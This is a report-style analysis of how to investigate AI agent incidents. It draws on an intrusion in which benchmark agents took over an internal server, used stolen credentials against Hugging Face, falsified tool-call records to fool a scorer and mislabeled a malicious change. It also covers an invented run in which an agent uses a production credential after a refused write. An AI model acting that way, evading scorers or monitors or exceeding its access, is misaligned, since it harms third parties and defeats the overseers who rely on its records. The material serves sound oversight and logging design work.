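An investigator reading a single transcript can usually do without exact times, because the order of the steps shows whether the agent acknowledged a limit before it acted. Exact times matter when the investigator compares the transcript with someone else's log. In the earlier example of a three-second tool call on a database with 40 writes per second, a one-second difference between the clocks left about 200 unrelated entries to sort through. An error of up to 12 seconds in either direction would leave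 1,080, and an error of up to five minutes would leave more than 24,000.

Resets removed other parts of the record. The agents ran in containers (isolated computing environments), and some containers reverted to an earlier state during a run. This erased the most recent part of the transcript and the agent's memory of it. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased 3–4% of the record of the agents' activity after they found the board. An unknown share of the transcripts also ended too early.

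A reset makes it harder to determine what an agent knew. One agent found messages on the board that it had written before a reset and noted in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them. If an agent read a warning before a reset, an investigator can't assume that it still knew about the warning afterward, even if the board contains the reply it wrote at the time.

The copy of the board may have gaps as well. Agents gained administrator access to Artifactory on July 13 and again on July 19, and OpenAI made the copy on July 20. The investigators saw agents try and fail to delete messages, but they had no transcripts from the days when agents could most easily have deleted them. They also saw almost nothing from before July 6, when OpenAI replaced an earlier Artifactory installation that agents had compromised. OpenAI says it preserved the old installation's storage, but the investigators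 received just one transcript from that period.

### Falsified tool calls

At least 96 of the transcripts contain tool calls that agents falsified. Each shows a command that never ran or an output that the command didn't produce. The agents were testing ways to deceive the scorer by making it look as if they had obtained the flag in the intended way.

All the falsified calls that the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognize. More careful forgeries would be harder to find, and the AI classifier missed some of the simple ones, including one by the agent that had started the board. Wijk and colleagues still doubt that large-scale falsification occurred, because they would expect to have found cases of intermediate severity and found none. Agents also sought to erase earlier entries from their transcripts, but the investigators saw no attempt succeed before July 13.

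In this case, the agents' reasoning was some of the best evidence that a tool call was false, although investigators usually have more reason to trust a record of actions than an agent's reasoning. The agents falsified tool calls but apparently left their reasoning alone. A search of all the transcripts found no agent that planned to manipulate its reasoning to fool the scorer, and many wrote openly about falsifying their tool calls. An investigator who had only the tool calls could easily have accepted a false output as real.

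The safest check is a log on a system the agent couldn't reach. If the agent in the invented run had falsified the record of its fourth step, the company's transcript might show a harmless command on the staging database, but the production database's log would still show the migration.

Falsifying a record is strong evidence of concealment, but the agents seem to have been hiding their behavior from an automated scorer. The investigators found only rare and weak signs that agents were trying to deceive people. In one of the clearest cases, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and described the change as temporary diagnostics.

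The two reports seem to conflict on how far the falsification reached. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but the investigators found falsified tool calls in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. OpenAI's graders and monitors may use different logs, or OpenAI may have meant only attempts to rewrite earlier entries, none of which the investigators saw succeed. Anyone who relies on these transcripts will need to know which explanation is right.

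### Relying on AI to read the transcripts

The investigators couldn't have read the transcripts themselves. Many were millions of tokens long. Suppose they averaged just one million, and that a person reads 20,000 tokens an hour. Reading all 1,300 would then take:

1,300 × 1,000,000 / 20,000 = 65,000 hours

That is more than 30 years of full-time work. The investigators instead had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators then checked selected passages by hand.

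The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One described the malicious change to the Hugging Face repository without making clear that it was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that this description might have been too harsh, because the agent that made the change had obtained approval from the other agents on the board.

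This kind of error can distort a diagnosis, because an analyst that accepts an agent's excuses will classify too many cases as innocent. If a second copy of the same model checks the work, it may only repeat the mistake. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that their anecdotes may portray the agents' reasoning too charitably.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents involved. OpenAI's internal research model made up the rest. The investigators didn't notice their analysis agents lying, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. Critics consider this one of the investigation's most serious weaknesses, since the method would fail if models were covering for one another. A model from another developer would at least be less likely to share the same biases.

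A deployer with a single incident has a much easier job. If the invented run took 200 model calls with 3,000 tokens of reasoning each, the full text would be 600,000 tokens, which would take about 30 hours to read. Someone at the model developer could read only the part between the refused write and the second migration command, which would take much less time.

### The terms OpenAI set

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. OpenAI had requested one of them, which was whether ExploitGym itself had contributed to the behavior. OpenAI also set the period to be investigated, June 26 to July 13, which excluded the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems that continued until July 19. The investigators were not to examine whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, how the behavior had arisen in training, or whether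 the agents would have done something worse under other circumstances.

The investigators also could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had shut it down, encrypted it and barred its own researchers from using it. That may have been a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators could not rerun the agents under changed conditions. They could report that agents mentioned impossible tasks and a wish to help their peers, but not how much the attack depended on either.

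OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It also limited verbatim excerpts of raw reasoning to 30, while the investigators' private report to OpenAI contained over 100. The investigators paraphrased some of the rest. A paraphrase can misrepresent what an agent knew, just as a reasoning summary can. Wijk and colleagues reduce this risk by marking every paraphrase and separately marking the phrases whose meaning they weren't sure of.

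The investigators could use the data only at OpenAI's offices, so they couldn't return to a transcript while finishing the report elsewhere. In one case, an agent agreed to run an experiment that would probably ruin its chances of passing, but the report does not establish whether the agent ran it.

Critics say this was not an independent investigation. OpenAI chose the period, approved the questions and could edit the result, and METR and Redwood depend on its goodwill for access to future incidents. Many critics praise the investigators' work but object to the terms. Some want a neutral body with the powers that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and a law requiring such investigations if companies won't accept them voluntarily.

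Wijk and colleagues respond to this concern in their report. METR's work depends on good relations with companies, and the investigators didn't want to discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. They acknowledge that these considerations influenced some of their decisions during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models. They were also free to say at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without letting them disclose the removal, and they said it hadn't.

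This is a reasonable defense of what the report contains. The report includes findings OpenAI can't have welcomed, such as the falsified transcripts, and OpenAI supplied the larger set of transcripts after the investigators pointed out how incomplete the early set was. But the defense doesn't address the objection about scope, because the statement on redactions covers information OpenAI removed but not questions the investigators never got to ask. Readers also can't tell which passages would have been blunter if METR hadn't needed OpenAI's cooperation.

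### What each company could establish

Hugging Face had only its own records. It shut out the attackers on July 13 and announced the intrusion on July 16. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Neither company knew then that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

They found the connection by comparing credentials. On July 19, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. The next day, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and warned Hugging Face. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the intrusion. It had also seen the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account in its own investigation.

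| Question | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| What happened on Hugging Face's servers? | Had its own server records | Had the agents' side of the record | Relied partly on the two companies' timelines |
| Who was responsible? | Established after comparing evidence with OpenAI | Established on July 20 | Identified the two models and their shares |
| Did the agents know it was out of scope? | Had no access to their reasoning | Had the raw reasoning | Found strong evidence in a sample |
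| How did the behavior arise? | Had no training records | Reviewed its training runs | Outside the agreed scope |
| Would other conditions have prevented it? | Had no access to the models | Ran some experiments afterward | Could not run the main model |

Only OpenAI has published an answer to the last two questions. OpenAI found in its training records that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during one of the runs that produced the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. In one training task, an agent broke into the place where the reference program was stored, copied it and received full credit. The research model had also trained while agents were already using an improvised message board, which may be why it later built another so quickly.

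OpenAI also created a new test of how often a model attacks outside systems during ExploitGym. The company reports that the rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and harness that customers get. This suggests that the setting was a major cause of the attacks, but the result is preliminary. The investigators didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to check it.

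OpenAI could have learned much of this earlier. Around May 26, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On June 27, responders to a security alert linked it to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory to communicate. On-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On July 5, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over Artifactory with administrator rights. It rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed two days later.

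During this time, the agents were writing down what they were doing and why. OpenAI says its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Only OpenAI could read what the agents wrote, so Hugging Face had no chance to notice the attack until they reached its servers.

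## Proposed standards for agent traces

OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered they were investigating the same incident because both had recorded the same credentials and server address. Several groups are drafting formats that would make such matches easier to find. Most are unfinished, and they are designed mainly to record what an agent did, not whether it understood that it was crossing a limit.

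### The drafts and their status

Companies already use OpenTelemetry's conventions for agent telemetry, but the conventions are unfinished, and OpenTelemetry's new repository had 123 open issues in May 2026. According to Greptime, recent versions added spans for retrieving stored information and for whole workflows. Retrieval spans could show that an agent searched its memory before acting, and workflow spans could connect the work of several agents.

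The international standards bodies ISO and IEC are developing a general standard for AI logs, ISO/IEC 24970. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that it had reached the final-draft stage by June 2026. The German standards body DIN lists its own edition as a project. In the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24970, a log entry can include a time, a source, an event type, a severity level and the recorded content. Each organization chooses which events to log according to risk, and must justify the precision of its timestamps. This requirement to justify precision might have prompted OpenAI to record times for individual actions in its ExploitGym transcripts.

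CEN's draft European standard, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), will build on the ISO work and is meant to help companies comply with the EU AI Act. It defines traceability as being able to reconstruct from logs whether a system operated as the version on the market and within its intended purpose. This definition doesn't address whether an agent knew about a limit. The draft's examples of events, such as changes in sensor readings, accuracy and processor use, also suit a factory monitoring system better than a coding agent.

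The Act requires logging for high-risk systems and retention of those logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that it doesn't specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. Amendments have delayed the high-risk requirements to December 2027 and August 2028. A coding agent like the one in the invented run would probably not count as high-risk.

The most detailed proposals for agents are drafts submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless its authors renew it. The drafts discussed here are individual proposals that the IETF has not endorsed.

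*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines a record with required fields for the agent's identity, the type of action, its outcome and the agent's trust level. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes connecting records across companies by linking what the user wanted, who delegated the work, what was authorized and what the agent executed. Two other drafts cover sessions. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) defines a format for a session's messages and metadata, and *AIVS* (Stone, 2026) packages a session's log into a file with a program for checking it. *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026) describes a log of when agents are created, changed or revoked.

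| Proposal | Status | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's AI conventions | In use, labeled "Development" | No official release from the new repository by August 21, 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft | Reached this stage by June 5, 2026 |
| CEN's logging standard | Draft open for comment | Enquiry began May 28, 2026; publication planned for May 2027 |
| Sharif | Individual Internet-Draft | August 19, 2026; expires February 19, 2027 |
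| Kuehlewind and Birkholz | Individual Internet-Draft | May 18, 2026; expires November 19, 2026 |
| Hood | Individual Internet-Draft | May 2026; expires November 27, 2026 |
| Birkholz and colleagues | Individual Internet-Draft | February 2026; this version expired August 29, 2026 |
| Stone | Individual Internet-Draft | March 2026; this version expired September 18, 2026 |

None of these was a finished standard on the dates shown. Birkholz and colleagues did base their format on logs from 1,452 sessions of five agent products, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. This suggests the format can represent what those products record, but it doesn't mean their vendors have adopted it.

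### Six fields that bear on intent

To find out whether the agent could see a limit, an investigator needs a record of the instruction or policy that governed the action. This record would also show which alternatives the agent was permitted to use. Kuehlewind and Birkholz come closest to including it, although the "intent" in their proposal is the user's, not the agent's. The drawback of keeping this record is that someone has to give every rule an identifier and link it to the actions it covers. Shi and DiFranzo note that a trace can record a tool call without the version of the policy that allowed it.

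Software can make that connection only for rules it can apply. In another individual IETF draft, Dembowski proposes checking each action against a policy before executing it and recording the result. If the company in the invented run had listed "release_db" as a production credential in such a policy, the check would have blocked the migration. But the ban was stated only in prose, so the check would have recorded that no rule applied. The record would therefore give the least information about limits stated only in prose, which are the easiest for agents to break.

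A reference to the exact context would let an investigator check whether the agent had both the ban and the server name when it chose its command. This takes little storage if the harness saves only the additions to each input and any compaction summaries. The format by Birkholz and colleagues covers the messages, but an investigator can't tell from the messages alone what compaction removed.

Sharif protects privacy partly by recording hashes of inputs and outputs. A hash can confirm that a saved text is the original, but it can't recover a text that nobody saved. If the company kept only a hash of the agent's input, it could not find out whether the input included the ban. Hashes also protect short texts poorly, because anyone can hash likely guesses and compare the results. A computer making a billion guesses a second could try every ten-digit phone number in ten seconds.

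Reasoning is the most useful field for deciding whether the agent registered the limit, and it can also help with questions of foresight, alternatives and concealment. A trace format can include a field for reasoning, and the working copy of the format by Birkholz and colleagues refers to example files of "reasoning artifacts". But with a hosted model, only the provider can supply the full text, and a harness that receives a summary can save only the summary.

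Providers could seal the reasoning instead of publishing it. The deployer would store an encrypted copy, and the provider would keep the key and use it only under agreed conditions, such as a serious incident. Providers already do part of this by returning encrypted blocks. Those blocks are meant to let the model continue its work, so a sealed record would also need rules about how long the provider keeps the key, who can request access, and who is told when someone uses the key.

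Storage would not be the main obstacle. At 200 model calls with 3,000 reasoning tokens each, and about 4 bytes a token, one run takes:

200 × 3,000 × 4 bytes = 2,400,000 bytes, or 2.4 MB

A company with 10,000 such runs a day would store 24 GB a day, or about 4.3 TB over six months. Providers would find it harder to manage the keys and agree to outside access than to store the data.

A record of refusals and blocks supports the fifth test, which checks what the agent did after something stopped it. Sharif's required outcome field and Dembowski's policy check could both capture some of these events, but the record is useful only if the tool distinguishes a refusal from an ordinary failure. The shell in the invented run reported no error for the refused write, so the company would have to write a dedicated database tool or a program that recognizes refusals in the shell's output.

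The tool that carries out an action could also issue a receipt stating its effect. This would help an investigator check for concealment and compare the final report with what happened. It would help with foresight only if the log also showed whether the agent saw the receipt. Dembowski's draft includes signed receipts, and Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose that different parties generate their own audit records. A receipt signed by the database is evidence that the database changed, but one signed by the harness shows only what the harness recorded. The owners of outside tools would have to issue the receipts and manage the signing keys, with little benefit to themselves.

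The easiest field to add is an explicit marker for missing data. It supports all eight tests, because an investigator needs to know whether an empty field means that nothing happened or that the system didn't record what happened. A few standard reasons would be enough, such as "not returned by provider", "removed for privacy", "deleted after 30 days" and "logging failed". The reason would also help an investigator decide whether the gap is itself evidence.

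The ISO draft already requires organizations to document what happens when the logging system fails, such as when its memory is full. CEN's definition of an event includes an expected change that did not occur, which could cover an expected log entry that never arrived. Neither provision requires companies to mark each incomplete entry, but they could easily do so.

### A record of the deciding step

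A record of the fourth step in the invented run could look like this. All details are invented, and the hashes are shortened to four characters.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Entry and run | Entry 213, run 5831 |
| Time | 14:32:07.418 UTC, from the harness's clock |
| Agent | Exact model and harness versions |
| Action | Apply the migration with credential "release_db" |
| Authority | User instruction 1: do not touch production. No permission recorded for "release_db" |
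| Policy check | No applicable rule |
| Context | Hash and storage location of the full input to this model call |
| Reasoning | 2,900 tokens, sealed; provider keeps the key for 12 months |
| Last block | Entry 211: write refused, credential is read-only |
| Effect | Receipt signed by the production database: column renamed. Not shown to the agent |
| Missing data | State of the live service: not collected |
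| Previous hash | a904 |
| Hash of this entry | 3fd2 |

From this record, the company would quickly learn that the agent had changed production using a credential it had no recorded permission to use, two entries after a refusal. The saved input would show whether the agent had enough information to identify the database. The word "production" in the receipt isn't evidence that the agent knew which database it was changing, because the agent never received the receipt. If nobody can open the sealed reasoning, the company still can't tell from the record whether the agent knowingly overstepped or made a careless error.

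A real harness should write the action and its effect as separate entries. If it waits for the receipt before writing anything and then crashes, the log will contain no record of the migration.

### Hash chaining

The last two fields in the record link it to the rest of the log. In a hash chain, the hash of each entry covers both the new event and the hash of the entry before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, event *n*)

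H is a hash function, which turns any text into a short code called a hash. Changing the text almost certainly changes the hash. Sharif and Stone both use SHA-256, a common hash function. Sharif also specifies a fixed way of writing out each record, because even an extra space would change the hash.

| Entry | Event | Previous hash | New hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 211 | Database refuses the write | 18e0 | 7c1e |
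| 212 | Agent finds "release_db" in a file | 7c1e | a904 |
| 213 | Agent runs the migration | a904 | 3fd2 |
| 214 | Tests pass | 3fd2 | 60bb |
| 215 | Agent sends its final report | 60bb | e85b |

Suppose someone changes entry 212 to "User supplies release_db". Its hash is no longer a904, so it doesn't match the hash stored in entry 213. To hide the change, they would have to recalculate every hash from 212 onward.

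Anyone with full control of the log can do this quickly. The company therefore needs to store the latest hash somewhere else or have it signed with a key that person doesn't have. If another company holds e85b, comparing it with the last hash in the altered chain will reveal the change. A separate copy of the latest hash also makes it possible to detect that someone has deleted the end of the log, since the first four entries would still form a valid chain without the fifth.

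The chain can't expose an entry that was false when the harness wrote it. If the agent gets the harness to record a harmless command on the staging database, the false entry will still pass the hash check. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion falsified tool calls in their transcripts, and hashing those transcripts afterward would have preserved the falsified calls along with the real ones.

Hood's proposal reduces this risk by having the platform that operates the log sign each entry with a key the agent doesn't control, so the agent can't forge entries in its own record. But Hood's log covers events such as the creation of an agent, and a platform that signed tool calls would still need accurate information about them. Investigators should also be careful with the checking program inside Stone's file, because someone who can forge the log might be able to replace the program too.

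### Objections to keeping more

A log with all six fields would contain a lot of sensitive material. The agent's context may include customer records, passwords and private messages, and the experts consulted by Pustozerova and colleagues warn of data leaks and attacks on the reporting systems themselves. The ISO draft mentions removing identifying details and limiting how long companies keep logs. But removing a server name could destroy the evidence that the agent knew where it was, and deleting logs too soon could leave investigators with nothing to examine. CEN's draft requires companies to keep logs of irreversible harms until they can identify the harm and its cause.

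A company can reduce this conflict by storing the content separately and putting only its hash in the chain. It can then delete a customer's data without breaking the chain. To stop people from guessing short texts from their hashes, it should add a random value to each text before hashing and delete that value with the text.

Providers and deployers also have trade secrets to protect. The context may include a company's instructions to its agent, and Shi and DiFranzo acknowledge that a full record can expose proprietary reasoning. Sealing helps because an outside investigator could read the passage between the refused write and the migration without publishing it. The provider would still have to give an outsider access, and might want to decide which passage was relevant.

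Employees also have reason to object, because logs of an agent's work show who gave it instructions, when they were working and how quickly they approved its requests. Shi and DiFranzo cite Chappidi and colleagues, who found that keeping records for accountability can change how people work, raise concerns about surveillance and provoke resistance. If managers use agent logs to rate staff, employees may move their work to tools that keep no log, which would leave investigators with less evidence.

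To address these concerns, Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving different people different views of one record, all linked by the same action identifier. For the migration in the invented run, their suggestions might look like this.

| Reader | View of the migration |
|---|---|
| Developer | Full sequence of calls, errors and the state of the project |
| Operator | Current risk, and whether anyone has responded |
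| Auditor | Permissions, policy version, approvals and the origin of each record |
| User | What the agent changed, and what can still be reversed |
| Affected customer | What happened to the service, who is responsible and how to request a correction |

This limits everyday access well, and the company could use the shared identifier to trace a customer's complaint to the right entry. But the auditor's view doesn't include the agent's reasoning, so an auditor could establish that the agent lacked permission but not whether it knew this. The company would need another view for incident investigators, which it could open for one run and a limited time.

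Whoever prepares a view could also leave out inconvenient entries. If the chain covers only hashes of the content, the company can give the auditor every link and withhold the content of some entries. The auditor could then verify the whole chain, see how many entries were withheld and ask why. This prevents hidden omissions but doesn't restrict managers who can open the full record, so employees would still need rules about how the company may use it.

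The risk that reasoning becomes a training target is harder to deal with. A developer might collect transcripts in which agents admit to breaking a rule, then train its next model to avoid such admissions. The model may learn to stop breaking rules, or only to stop admitting it. If 60% of agents that knowingly broke a rule said so explicitly before this training and only 10% did afterward, investigators would lose most of the admissions, and the lack of one would be almost no evidence that an agent didn't know it was breaking a rule.

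A standard could forbid developers from using sealed reasoning in training and require them to log every use of the key that unseals it. Developers could still correct the behavior itself. OpenAI, for example, could stop rewarding agents for breaking into the place where a reference program is stored, without scoring their reasoning about the break-in. However, a developer can read the reasoning before sealing it, so the log would not show whether the developer had used an unsealed copy in training.

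## What incident reports ask for and what they could ask for

The draft trace formats are voluntary, but some companies are legally required to keep logs and report incidents. These duties mostly depend on harm, so a company generally has to file the same report whether its agent knowingly broke a rule or made a mistake. The one law discussed here that mentions deception requires very little evidence of it.

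### Logs under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's logging rules cover high-risk systems, such as those that manage critical infrastructure. *Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires these systems to be able to automatically record events throughout their lifetime that help people identify risks and monitor the system in use. It lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must include when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result.

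Article 19 requires providers to keep logs for at least six months, and Article 26(6) gives deployers a similar duty. The providers' duty covers only logs "under their control" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 19*). If an agent's reasoning sits on a deployer's server in encrypted form and the provider has the key, it isn't obvious that either company controls a readable log. Six months may also be too short. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker could corrupt an agent so gradually that the minimum period ends before anyone notices.

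A log can also leave out what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, an ICML 2026 paper, argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough to satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work. Many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or a lack of oversight. In the invented run, an investigator would want to know whether anyone was available to answer when the database rejected the first write, because that affects whether the agent could realistically have asked for help.

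These delayed rules take effect on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, attributes the heavier-than-expected burden on companies partly to late technical standards.

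### Serious incidents in the EU

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. The requirement has applied since August 2, 2026, so on paper a provider could have to report an incident more than a year before it has to keep the logs that would explain what happened.

The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, regardless of what the agent knew. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), these consequences are death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that a compromised agent triggers the duty to report only if it causes one of these harms.

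The Act also excludes testing before a system reaches the market, unless it takes place in real-world conditions. This could matter for incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion, most of which involved an internal research model in a test that OpenAI meant to isolate. The exclusion doesn't make clear whether such a test counts as real-world testing once the agents get out.

A provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, 10 days if someone died, or 2 days if the incident disrupted critical infrastructure. The first report can be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action.

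One rule in the European Commission's *Article 73* is particularly useful for diagnosis. Until it has informed the authorities, a provider may not investigate by altering the AI system in a way that could affect later evaluation of the causes. So a provider couldn't experiment on its only copy of a harness, because then nobody could rerun the original. The rule doesn't cover the system's surroundings, so a company could still destroy evidence by restoring a damaged database, as might have happened after the Replit deletion.

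The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), published in September with a reporting template, describes incident reports as an early warning system that should reveal harmful patterns and as a way to hold providers accountable. According to the law firm Freshfields, the duty to report passes to the deployer if the deployer can't reach the provider, for example because the provider doesn't answer within 24 hours. The deployer, which has the least access to the agent's reasoning, would then have to explain the incident.

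Who built the product can determine which authority receives the report. The European Commission's AI Office generally supervises a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company or corporate group developed both. If coding agents counted as high-risk, OpenAI's Codex would probably fall under the AI Office, while an agent combining Cursor's harness with Anthropic's model would fall under a national authority. The AI Office can request information and inspect companies' premises, whereas METR and Redwood could examine OpenAI's transcripts only because OpenAI invited them.

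The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring an explanation of why an incident happened. Under its Commitment 9, providers of models that pose systemic risks report serious incidents to the AI Office. Pustozerova and colleagues consider the code the EU's most detailed instrument on incident reporting. They note that, according to the code, companies can't gather all the necessary information after an incident.

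Ezell and colleagues quote the third draft of the code, which required a root cause analysis describing the outputs that led to the incident and the factors behind them. It also required the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". The quality of the report depends on what the provider recorded. When they wrote their paper in 2025, the EU had not explained how to conduct the analysis or what information to base it on. A provider could write that its agent "used the wrong credential" and treat that as the root cause.

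### California's deception clause

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the law, which defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
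- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring".

Only the fourth kind requires deception, and it can apply even when no harm occurs. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, through a single incident of certain types. According to a California Legislature analysis, amendments to the bill limited some of the other kinds to cases that cause harm.

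A developer that applies the fourth definition has to determine whether the agent concealed anything, as in the sixth test. This can be hard to do even with good evidence. In the Hugging Face intrusion, agents falsified tool calls to fool a scorer. OpenAI was using ExploitGym to test hacking skills, so the exception for evaluations designed to elicit deception might not apply. A lawyer could still argue that a benchmark's scorer isn't part of the developer's monitoring, or that small experiments with false tool calls don't materially increase catastrophic risk.

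The clause also covers only deception of the developer. If the agent in the invented run hid the second credential from the software company, it deceived a customer, so SB 53 would not require a report.

SB 53 requires the state's incident reporting form to include four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer reporting deception has to explain why it believes the model was deceptive, but doesn't have to submit a transcript, the model's reasoning, or an experiment as evidence.

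The developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The developer may amend the report later. OpenAI identified its agents' role in the Hugging Face intrusion on July 20, so a 15-day deadline would have fallen on August 4. The outside investigators found the falsified tool calls only during their visit on August 15–16. If the developer never has to amend its report, evidence found this late may not reach the state.

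New York's law on frontier models, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### The OECD's definitions and public databases

The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, published a common reporting framework in 2025 with 29 criteria for describing AI incidents, so that countries can compare them. Ezell and colleagues use the OECD's definition of an AI incident, which also depends on harm. It covers events in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads to harm to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to an incident is a hazard. If the agent in the invented run had changed production without causing an outage, the company could have reported the change as a hazard.

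Public databases lack the information needed to explain most incidents, because they rely on news articles and voluntary reports. Ezell and colleagues point out that the OECD's incident monitor and the AI Incident Database don't collect logs, system details or information about tools. Paeth and colleagues describe a similar problem with two crashes involving the same self-driving vehicle, one with unexpected braking and the other with a misidentified stop sign. A database that records only the type of harm and a broad technical cause could classify them as the same failure. It could also fail to distinguish an agent that mistook production for staging from one that recognized production and changed it anyway.

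### Linking causes to records

Ezell and colleagues based their proposal on methods for studying human error in fields such as aviation. In their framework, system factors, including an agent's training, its standing instructions and the code of its harness, make it prone to certain failures. Contextual factors, such as an unclear task, excessive permissions or misleading information, then set off an incident. The most immediate cause is a cognitive error in what the agent notices, understands, decides or does.

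Several of these causes could apply to the invented run at once.

| Kind of cause | Possible example in the invented run | Records that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| System | Training rewarded the agent for passing tests by any means | Training details, change logs, harness logs |
| Contextual | Someone left a production credential in a project file with a vague label | User's instructions, files the agent read, tool permissions |
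| Cognitive | The agent misread the label, or understood it and ignored the ban | Reasoning trace, actions and messages, times |

An investigator who finds the badly labeled credential has found a real cause and something to fix, but still doesn't know whether the agent knowingly overreached.

The transcript of a single run may not show system factors. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o overly flattering. OpenAI later suggested that several changes had each looked beneficial but might together have caused the problem. Change logs could show an investigator which changes to examine, even if the agent never mentioned them.

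The framework's short list of records for cognitive errors seems too narrow because it leaves out prompts and outside information. An investigator has to know that a line was in an agent's context before they can show that the agent overlooked it.

Ezell and colleagues also separate what companies should put in a report from what they should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

| Category | In the report | Kept for investigators |
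|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted logs, or parts that contain nothing sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and other components, with times and identifiers |
| System | Links to public documentation, exact version, settings such as temperature and random seed | Training details, change logs, arrangements for access to the model |
| Tools | Name and version, what the tool can do and reach, how to use it, any login requirements, user data it collects | Attempted actions, results, errors, how the agent got access, the tool's state before and after |

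The record of how the agent got access could be especially useful for the invented run. Ezell and colleagues' examples are credentials from the user, credentials from the developer and an account the agent created for itself. The agent in the invented run instead found a credential in a file, so the form would need another option or a space to explain.

This division protects private data, but it leaves most of the evidence about what information an agent had outside the report. Someone therefore has to request the retained records before the company deletes them. Ezell and colleagues recommend storing logs longer in risky settings, such as when an agent can use someone's account to make purchases. They also recommend that companies prepare secure ways for investigators to simulate serious incidents again with the original model.

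### Memory, delegation and autonomy

Pustozerova and a co-editor combined input from 23 experts into a list of 17 elements for security incident reports. The list includes the records of memory and delegation that would help trace a lost limit. These records also matter for attacks, because an attacker can plant an instruction in memory long before the agent acts on it.

Several elements compare what was possible with what happened. A report would include the autonomy the company allowed and the autonomy the agent exercised, the tools it could use and the tools it used, and the planned arrangement of sub-agents and the one that operated during the incident. Pustozerova and colleagues compare this to phone apps, which often request more permissions than they use. In the invented run, the difference would matter if company policy required approval for database changes but the harness let the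 agent make them without it.

Delegation records show who assigned the task, which agents passed it on and whose authority each tool call used. In the invented run, recording the identity behind each call would make the switch to "release_db" easy to find, even for someone who couldn't understand the migration script.

Pustozerova and colleagues say their description of the agent could also help with incidents that an AI itself causes, such as the OpenAI and Anthropic intrusions. They have not decided which elements should be mandatory.

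### The two proposals and the eight tests

The table compares the two lists. The records under Ezell and colleagues are mostly ones that companies would keep for investigators.

| Test | Ezell and colleagues | Pustozerova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Was the limit in view? | Complete model inputs | Message histories, all data read, origin of outside data |
| 2. Did the agent register the limit? | Reasoning trace | All reasoning tokens |
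| 3. Did it foresee the effect? | Reasoning trace, information from tools, usage instructions | Reasoning tokens, data read |
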